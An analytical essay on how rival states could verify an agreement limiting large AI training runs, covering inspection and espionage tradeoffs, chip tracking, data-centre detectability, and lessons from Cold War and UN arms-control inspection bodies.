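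Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but political actors decide what counts as "adequate" within that range. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Whether this was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made evasion easiest, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be. In a letter to Khrushchev, President Kennedy (1963) mentioned the concern of Congress as one reason for insisting on inspections, though not the main one.

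Coe and Vaynman reply that such domestic disputes matter only because inspection is dangerous. If it were safe, both governments could grant whatever access the most suspicious faction demanded. This is a good answer to opponents who would be satisfied by some level of inspection, but not to those who dislike the agreement itself. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1961 that the existing pause in testing delayed weapons development, and no number of inspections would have removed that objection.

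### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that in AI these problems would make one another worse. Suppose State B agrees to report every week how many chips each of its data centres is using. Its security agencies realise that State A could combine these reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a new model will be ready. State B therefore reports less, and State A becomes less certain that State B is complying. Opponents of the agreement in State A use this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and makes State B more afraid of espionage. Advances in AI would speed up the cycle, because State A could extract more secrets from the same reports, including old ones it has stored.

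The historical evidence is strongest for the early steps. Britain, the Soviet Union and Iraq all resisted access for fear of what inspectors would learn. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing and largely presumed that they were.

The evidence that uncertainty leads states to demand more access is mixed. The United States kept asking Iraq for more access, but in the test-ban talks it lowered its demand from 20 inspections to seven, and then reportedly to about four. In the missile talks, it dropped its demand to visit any site at any time. A stricter standard also need not increase the fear of espionage, since the factory sensor provided assurance without revealing Soviet missile designs.

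AI would plausibly speed up the cycle, but this is still conjecture because no rival states have yet run such a system. AI might also help the inspected state, which could use the same analysis to check what a report would reveal before sending it.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The inspection system itself should separate the compliance signal, such as whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations, from everything else an inspector could learn, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest. It should also let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

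This is difficult because even yes-or-no answers reveal something when a verifier can ask repeatedly. One answer contains at most one bit, but weekly answers about 100 data centres could contain 5,200 bits a year, and the date on which an answer changes may also be revealing. Daley therefore wants experts to test what an adversary could infer from many answers together and from combining them with other data. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown filterability would work against a state adversary.

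He would also have experts test possible ways to evade the agreement, under assumptions set in advance, so that politicians could not cite every imaginable trick as proof that it was unverifiable. The results would not settle the dispute if either state distrusted the experts.

### What a third party would change

A trusted third party could inspect a state's sites without showing the rival what it saw. In the earlier example, the prover could open 95% of its sites to the third party, which would catch 96.5% of undeclared runs and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". The rival would learn almost nothing that it could use in a race. An agreement would then be possible even with a state that would be deterred only by a detection chance of at least 94%.

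Coe and Vaynman make the same general point and identify two ways a third party could fail. It might favour one side and conceal that side's cheating, or a rival's spies might infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

The more the states could gain by cheating, the surer they must be that the third party is honest. Let q be the chance that the third party would suppress evidence against the prover. The chance of detecting cheating is then 0.965 × (1 − q). This stays above 0.94 only if q is below about 3%, but it stays above 0.4 even if q is as high as 58%. Two states with little to gain by cheating could therefore rely on a third party they thought was probably biased. If either hoped for a decisive lead, the other would have to be almost certain that the third party was honest.

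Bias in the third party makes it easier for the prover to cheat, whereas penetration endangers the prover, because the third party would hold secrets from nearly all the prover's sites in one place. A state might therefore refuse a third party as firmly as it would refuse its rival's inspectors, and Chatham House expects China to do so. Khrushchev also objected to a third party's authority, complaining that American proposals would subject the Soviet defence programme "to the will of a third party". His government wanted three people, rather than a single administrator, to run the detection system.

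Reporting only a verdict also has drawbacks. A state that is told only "not compliant" cannot show its allies the evidence, and it will struggle to choose a proportionate response without knowing how large the violation was. The two governments would also still have to decide how large an undeclared run the third party must be able to detect, and how reliably. Domestic opponents could still dispute whether that standard was adequate, even if a third party applied it.

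### Have spies and satellites already exposed the secrets?

Rivals already spy on each other, so inspection might expose little new. This is a fair reply to a state that treats everything as secret, because the tradeoff depends only on what inspection adds. If State A knows from satellites where State B's largest data centres are, State B loses little by letting inspectors confirm it.

In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman describe, the CIA expected the United States to gain more general information than the Soviet Union from mutual inspection, because the Soviet system was so closed. But it expected the Soviet Union to learn a lot about atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was limited at the time.

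Satellites cannot fully replace inspectors because they do not show what a data centre's chips are computing. Spies may learn more, but they are not dependable. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A state also rarely knows which of its secrets a rival has stolen, so it tends to keep guarding all of them.

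Existing espionage can make inspection more dangerous, because a narrow compliance report may supply the one fact missing from a rival's other intelligence. Daley accepts that safeguards within an agreement cannot control what national intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

Where outside observation is good enough, states can do without inspectors, but they may have to change what they limit. The satellites that made SALT I possible could see launchers but not the missiles, so the agreement limited silos and submarines. An AI agreement on the same principle might limit the number and size of data centres instead of the training runs inside them. Checking compliance would expose few secrets, but a state could use all its permitted data centres for one enormous run without breaking any rule.

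## What makes advanced AI harder to check than missiles or uranium?

States can learn a good deal about a rival's AI equipment but much less about how the rival uses it. An inspector who finds a missile in a silo knows what it is for, and one who tests uranium can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade material. But an inspector who visits a data centre full of AI chips learns that its owner can carry out very large computations, not which ones the chips have run.

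### What shows from the outside

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips turn electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is conspicuous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the difficulty of hiding a data centre changes with its size, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization it sustains the 4 × 10^14 assumed earlier, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take and what an observer could see.

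| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 29 days | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

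A state would need about 8,000 of these chips at a single site to finish within a year, and a site that size is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres in satellite images, which found every centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study using public images and that intelligence agencies may do better. Detection would be harder if a state tried to hide a site, and they could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

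Electricity records may not be enough to identify a data centre, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. The verifier would also need the prover's electricity companies to cooperate.

Newer chips shorten all these times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which reached customers in late 2024, do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the same numerical precision. At 40% use, 100,000 of them would finish the run in 12 days and 10,000 in 116 days. Lower precision can roughly halve these times, so an agreement would have to define what counts as one operation. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, improving by about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a run that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 2.4 megawatts in three years,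 well below what Clymer's program could find.

### The same chips do permitted and prohibited work

Most AI work would continue under the agreement, on chips that could also carry out an undeclared training run. A state with a million H100s has 365 million chip-days each year, and a run of 10^26 operations takes only 0.8% of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time to rule out such a run.

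Measurements from outside the chips offer some help. Chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions (inference). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. It treats power draw, heat and network traffic as clues to what a data centre is doing. But a state could disguise these signs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might accept 20% slower training, adding only about a week to a 29-day run, to make the run look like inference.

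Chips that could run models but not train them would remove much of the ambiguity. Companies such as Groq now sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that a determined state might still find a way to train models on them.

Inspectors can measure enriched uranium months later because it stays enriched, but they cannot examine a chip to find out what it computed in the past. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical traces. A chip that spent March on a secret run looks the same in April as one that spent March answering questions. The run would have used about 70 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, but so would permitted work on the same chips. The evidence therefore has to come from records made while the chips are working, which could then be checked with monitoring devices or by repeating the computations.

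Deciding how often to inspect is also harder for AI. Nuclear inspectors can estimate a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse see no reliable equivalent for AI, because nobody can predict well what a model will be able to do after a given amount of training. Inspectors can, however, estimate a breakout time for a fixed compute threshold. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could cross 10^26 operations between one monthly inspection and the next, and the same number of Blackwell chips could do it twice.

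Where other checks fail, the draft treaty would require the state to switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This check is convincing, but it also stops all permitted work.

### Proving that nothing is missing

A state can support its declaration of a site by letting inspectors in, but this cannot show that it has no undeclared sites. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. As a partial answer, they note that the supply of chips is finite, so the more chips a verifier has accounted for, the smaller any secret programme can be.

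Public accounting still falls far short of what the agreement would need. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry and puts the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI had located 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

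A state with a million hidden H100s working together could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three days. To rule out a rival completing one in a year, a verifier would have to know that it was hiding fewer than 8,000 H100s, or 0.04% of the world's stock. Nuclear accounting can be almost as demanding. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and a large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes a year, so inspectors there are looking for a loss of 0.1% of annual output.

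Two governments that wanted an agreement could narrow the gap considerably, because they could draw on declarations, company sales records and secret intelligence that Epoch AI did not have. But researchers have given less attention to finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate on controlling chips whose location is known. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to show that a data centre's declared work accounts for all the data going in and out, but excludes the search for undeclared chips.

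### Runs that split or shrink

A state could divide a training run on 100,000 chips among several sites. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use and too little for the satellite program to detect reliably. If splitting the run made it 30% slower, it would take 38 days instead of 29.

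Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though it used its own fast network and did not need to hide the work. Newer methods let sites combine their results less often, so the links between them need less capacity. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing improvements to these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that they make it much more feasible to split a run into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold, but expresses uncertainty about how likely anyone is to try it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the methods keep scaling up, the physical signs of the largest training runs could fade within a decade. A secret run on this scale would also need equipment, staff and data links at every site, any of which might reveal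 it.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 10,000 H100s for 290 days. After about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one, 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. Those chips would fit in a building that looks like a small hospital from above.

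How much this matters depends on what the states fear. If each mainly fears that the other will pull ahead, large training runs will probably remain the ones to watch, because whoever has the most compute can use the better algorithms too. If they fear a specific ability, such as help with making biological weapons, they would have to keep lowering the threshold. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set limits on training, ranging from 10^27 operations down to 10^24. A thousand H100s could reach the lowest limit in 29 days.

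A state can also make a model more capable without a new training run. Reasoning models give better answers when they spend more computation on each question, so a state could declare a training run truthfully and then gain an advantage from inference that it had no duty to report. Barnett thinks this may force governments to monitor inference as well, although dangerous amounts of it might need large clusters that they would already be watching. He is more worried about models that can do AI research, because they could help find better algorithms faster through inference alone.

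### A finished model is easy to copy

The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. They fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could transfer them in under 15 minutes. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it.

Late detection is therefore less useful than it is for weapons. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a banned missile, but a state that deleted every copy of a model could not prove it had done so. Ordinary training makes the problem worse because engineers keep copies of the model on many chips and save versions along the way. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He works at MIRI, as do Scher and Thiergart, and his case for acting early supports the halt MIRI wants. But a government that opposed a halt would face the same difficulty.

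### The supply chain is narrower than uranium's

Many countries have uranium deposits, but the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that produce leading AI chips, so inspectors could plausibly watch every plant.

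If states tracked every new chip from the factory to its data centre, they would need to search thoroughly for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to remain workable even if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. It would also help against training runs split across several sites, because tracked chips are counted wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. A secret stock of chips would gradually become outdated, though better algorithms would make it more useful.

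Tracking can miss smuggled chips, which may have no records, and Barnett notes that a state expecting an agreement could stockpile chips before it took effect. Most of the companies with the best records are based in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. China might doubt their reports, while the United States would want to inspect the Chinese factories that supply Huawei. The industry's concentration reduces the number of places to check, but the two states would still have to agree on who checks them.

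### What could states verify now, and in five years?

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wanted conclusions that would hold even if conditions became difficult for verifiers. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
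- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail, so checks must be compatible with secrecy.

They then judged how far states could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
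| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits apply because a state that shares knowledge or chips must be willing to accept the risk of misuse. The agreement to declare large training runs is a form of regulating computations in data centres, which states cannot verify today but might be able to within five years. Verification would require either new monitoring equipment or secure chip features, as well as a neutral data centre where checks could run on secret data.

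These are expert judgments that no states have tested, and the five years begin only when governments start serious work. Harack and colleagues make a stronger case for checking known data centres than for finding hidden ones, which they would do through national intelligence and by relying on the finite supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that detecting hidden sites is the weaker part of the system, and it is weaker still on the assumption that training can be spread over small sites.

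### Can inspectors replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue that states do not need to wait for all of this technology, because greater physical access can often replace it. For example, a state could track a rival's chips by having them report their own location, which they estimate by timing signals to servers around the world. However, a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reports, and chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away. Inspectors could instead visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think states could set this up within a year.

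Their argument is strongest for questions that an inspector can answer by looking, such as how many chips a site has, how they are connected and whether they are switched on. It is weaker for determining which computation is running. Inspectors could check that the cables between small groups of chips were too slow for a large training run, but a stricter check might require access to the code. Access to declared sites also cannot reveal an undeclared one.

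Scale is also a problem. Harack and colleagues consider frequent, detailed inspections of millions of chips infeasible, and would have inspectors make an initial check, visit at random and return after maintenance. They are more optimistic about secrecy, because a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, the equipment and the connections. If they are right, and states keep their AI chips away from other military equipment, these inspections would reveal fewer secrets than visits to missile bases did.

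Scher and Thiergart also assume that the major powers have the kind of political will that the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. With less commitment, governments might refuse the access that was supposed to make up for the missing technology.

### Rules on building AI and rules on using it

An agreement can restrict how states develop models or how they deploy them. Development is easier to check because large training runs are few and need many chips for weeks or months. To enforce a rule on deployment, a verifier may have to know about every copy of a model and what each one is doing. Scher and Thiergart think this might be possible if the weights never left a few closely watched data centres. If the weights had leaked, or the state had deliberately moved them, the verifier would also have to search any other cluster large enough to run the model.

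Weapons are the hardest case. Suppose two states agree that no drone may attack a person without a human's approval. The software that makes the decision might run on a small chip inside each drone. A state could show inspectors a compliant version and install a different one after they left. Inspectors who examined the software closely enough to understand it might also learn how to deceive the drone. Even a list of the chips' locations could help an enemy attack them. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" forecast applies most clearly to agreements like this one.

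Rules on development can make some rules on deployment unnecessary, but only if they take effect before someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett would limit training but let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that those models are not that dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use wherever it could run, including on clusters too small for satellites to find.

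## Have past treaties found a third party both sides trusted?

Since 1946, rival governments have tried several times to use an outside body to help control each other's weapons. They divided the four jobs differently each time, and the results suggest which ones a powerful state will hand over.

### An atomic authority without a veto

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant in the world and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise misuse. Baruch expected ownership to make inspection simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation regardless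 of its stated purpose. He also wanted to prevent states from using their Security Council veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

The order of steps favoured the United States, which would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Stalin later approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing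 Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would not have seen a new authority answering to a similar majority as neutral.

A more neutral authority might have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and thought Stalin understood that President Truman would not give up his weapons either. If so, neither state wanted restraint, and no third party could have changed that. Still, the same dispute over who goes first would probably arise in an AI agreement if the leading state offered to limit its training runs only after inspectors had counted its rival's chips.

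### Khrushchev and the neutral administrator

By early 1961, negotiators in Geneva had agreed that a single impartial administrator would run the inspection system for a nuclear test ban. On 21 March the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent and proposed a council of three, one each from the Soviet Union, the West and the uncommitted countries. The council could act only if all three agreed. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote in a memorandum reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1961) that the proposal would in effect nullify independent inspection. He feared that the same principle would make controls on other weapons unreliable.

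Khrushchev's distrust had a recent cause. TIME's *Russia* traced the idea of a three-member council to the Congo crisis of 1960, in which the UN Secretary-General, the Swede Dag Hammarskjöld, had outmanoeuvred the Soviet Union. On 10 April 1961 Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men", according to The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), a New Zealand newspaper report that drew on Lippmann's account. Lippmann took this to mean that the Soviet Union would cooperate only if it had a veto over administration as well as policy.

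Khrushchev's objection was reasonable, because an administrator would have had to decide which tremors looked suspicious, whom to hire and how hard to press a reluctant host, and neither side could have predicted those decisions from his nationality. But the Soviet remedy would have avoided biased inspections by making it almost certain that no unwelcome inspection took place. Clear rules about when an inspection must take place would also have limited the administrator's discretion.

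### Two neutrals for each side in Korea

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 had already set up a body balanced between two camps, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The United Nations Command, which led the American and allied forces, chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) explains that "neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea.

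The commission's task was to prevent an arms build-up. Each side could replace soldiers and weapons one for one, but only through five ports of entry in each half of the country. Ten inspection teams watched the ports, and ten mobile teams could investigate suspected violations elsewhere. Each camp supplied half the officers on each team.

In the North, the inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. Their counts always matched North Korea's figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, inspected the railway station at Sinuiju and found boxes of apples, but the United Nations Command had evidence that arms were arriving by other routes. Grafström thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. Inspectors who watched only declared data centres would likewise miss whatever happened at undeclared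 ones.

In October 1953, the United Nations Command asked for an inspection of an airfield where it believed North Korea had hidden newly imported fighter planes. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. According to the British government's account in Hansard (1954), the record of the UK Parliament, the team eventually saw many new combat aircraft there. Its hosts claimed the planes had arrived before the armistice, but said the log books were not available. The four members could not agree on a report. By the British account, a vote of two against two could stop an inspection, the host could restrict it, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members could prevent a joint finding. By the end of February 1954, the United Nations Command had reported bringing in 2,434 combat aircraft, and the other side had reported none.

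Similar restrictions applied in the South from April 1954, according to a Swiss officer's history that Jonsson cites. The South Korean government had never considered the commission neutral, and a police chief encouraged its Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety.

Sweden and Switzerland were in a weak position because their neutrality was valuable to them. They thought the inspections were futile, but they did not want to harm their relations with China and the Soviet Union by leaving on American terms. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records that they had decided not to withdraw unless both sides agreed. A neutral country may judge the facts impartially and still avoid a confrontation that its job requires.

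On 31 May 1956, the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission's inspections in South Korea. According to the State Department, the Command argued that one party to a contract may take a "remedial step" when the other has failed to comply. No court examined this claim, so the Command itself decided whether the suspension was justified. A year later it also suspended the limits on new weapons. The American scholar Fred Iklé concluded that the commission was not neutral, because communist states had half the votes, and could not supervise, because North Korea could block access.

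The commission continued without its inspectors. Jonsson thinks it still contributed to peace, and finds that both sides wanted it to stay after 1957. But North Korea told the Czech delegation to leave in January 1993, after Czechoslovakia had become a democracy (Olsa, 2013, *Images shed light on work of Czechoslovakia*). North Korea had apparently valued Czechoslovakia more as an ally on the commission than as a neutral observer. Poland's part ended in 1995, according to Dodis (2023), a Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents.

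### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War. A single executive chairman ran it, first the Swede Rolf Ekeus and later the Australian Richard Butler, so its leadership could not deadlock over a vote. It was weaker at keeping secrets because it depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence.

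Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999) describes an eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM had asked for. The United States installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

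UNSCOM apparently did not know about another operation. In March 1996, UNSCOM began sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter who relied on documents and unnamed officials, found that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. One official said the United States did not want its access to depend on a multinational body that might not last. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew overhead, but could not identify the source.

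Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians had often taken the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it. If Gellman's sources were right, equipment used in the commission's name could serve one side even if the commission's leaders were honest. Neither the commission nor Iraq would have found the hidden antennas, although both could inspect the relay stations. A device that monitors a rival's data centre could raise the same suspicion.

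Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. That would give governments fewer chances to spy through inspectors, though a UN employee can also spy, and much of the expertise belongs to the states with the largest weapons programmes. The same panel found that the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes no longer existed. UNSCOM therefore did well at observing a defeated state that could not freely refuse it. Two equal powers would have to admit a similar body voluntarily, and UNSCOM's record at keeping secrets gives them little reason to do so.

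### The atomic agency and incomplete declarations

Most of the world accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. The inspectors are international staff with a duty of confidentiality. A state may refuse particular inspectors, which helps protect it against spying but also lets it remove good inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors in the country.

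Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in place. Iraq was also secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors were visiting. Their routine work was to check only what Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency's members agreed in 1997 on an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples from the surroundings. Each state decides whether to accept it.

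In North Korea, the agency did find that a declaration was incomplete. In 1992 the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. One form of plutonium decays slowly into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when North Korea separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from separating it. The inspectors could tell that some plutonium was missing from the declaration, but not whether it was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

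The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, relying partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused and complained that the inspectors were using intelligence from a hostile state. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's 35-government board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency had observed and judged the breach years before the test, but enforcement depended on great powers that disagreed about what to do.

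The IAEA does not act as a third party between the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, Russia and China. These states choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, can later withdraw them, and do not have to show the agency any warheads.

### Great powers did admit inspectors to chemical weapons

The best example of rivals accepting an outside observer is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in The Hague in 1997. Its inspectors checked the stocks that the United States and Russia declared, and stayed at the destruction plants to watch the work. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Together with six other states, they destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

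The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, so the Chemical Weapons Convention required them to give up little that they wanted to keep. For them the treaty was fairly shallow, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, but their compliance still shows that each could let the OPCW's international staff into a military site without a disaster.

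The OPCW has had less success with undeclared weapons. Its treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot lawfully refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment and restrict what the inspectors see. A US law, however, allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In March 2018, about six months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone used a nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was, but Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection in Russia.

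Russia also resisted when the OPCW began to assign blame for chemical attacks. In 2017 it used its veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against the change and rejected the later findings. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

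### Shared data and separate verdicts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires states to trust its organisation with less. The organisation is based in Vienna and runs a worldwide network of seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors and air samplers. Most of the 337 planned facilities already work. Host countries usually operate the stations, but digital signatures on the data let others detect tampering.

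Every member can receive the raw data as well as the organisation's analysis, and the treaty leaves each state to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that suspects the analysts in Vienna of bias can have its own scientists examine the same recordings, and it can check any station it doubts against stations in other countries. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

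Monitoring for nuclear tests works partly because an explosion sends waves through the ground to stations in other countries, so the state that carried out the test cannot keep the evidence to itself. Nothing comparable crosses a border when a state trains an AI model. The data would have to come from inside the state's data centres, and sharing all of it with every treaty member could expose secrets.

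The treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other required states have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and even then they would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Governments have therefore accepted the monitoring network without bringing the rest of the treaty into force.

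Scientists had spent two decades preparing the network. In 1976, a UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together specialists from both Cold War blocs under Swedish chairmen. In its first trial, in 1984, the group exchanged mainly simple seismic measurements, such as a wave's arrival time. It held a second trial in 1991 and began a third in 1995, exchanging much fuller recordings and trying out a central data centre. The group did not decide whether to ban tests, so governments could take part without committing themselves to a ban. When formal negotiations began in 1994, negotiators could start from equipment and procedures that scientists from rival states had already used together.

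Rivals could do similar work on AI before they want an agreement, perhaps by testing monitoring devices on older chips and harmless models. This might go faster than the seismologists' work, which went on for long periods when no treaty was being negotiated. But the scientists in Geneva could share their data more easily, because seismic recordings reveal relatively little about a country's other secrets.

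### Missile treaties without a third party

The agreements that limited the two largest nuclear arsenals gave none of the four jobs to an outside body. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant, and the arrangement lasted 13 years.

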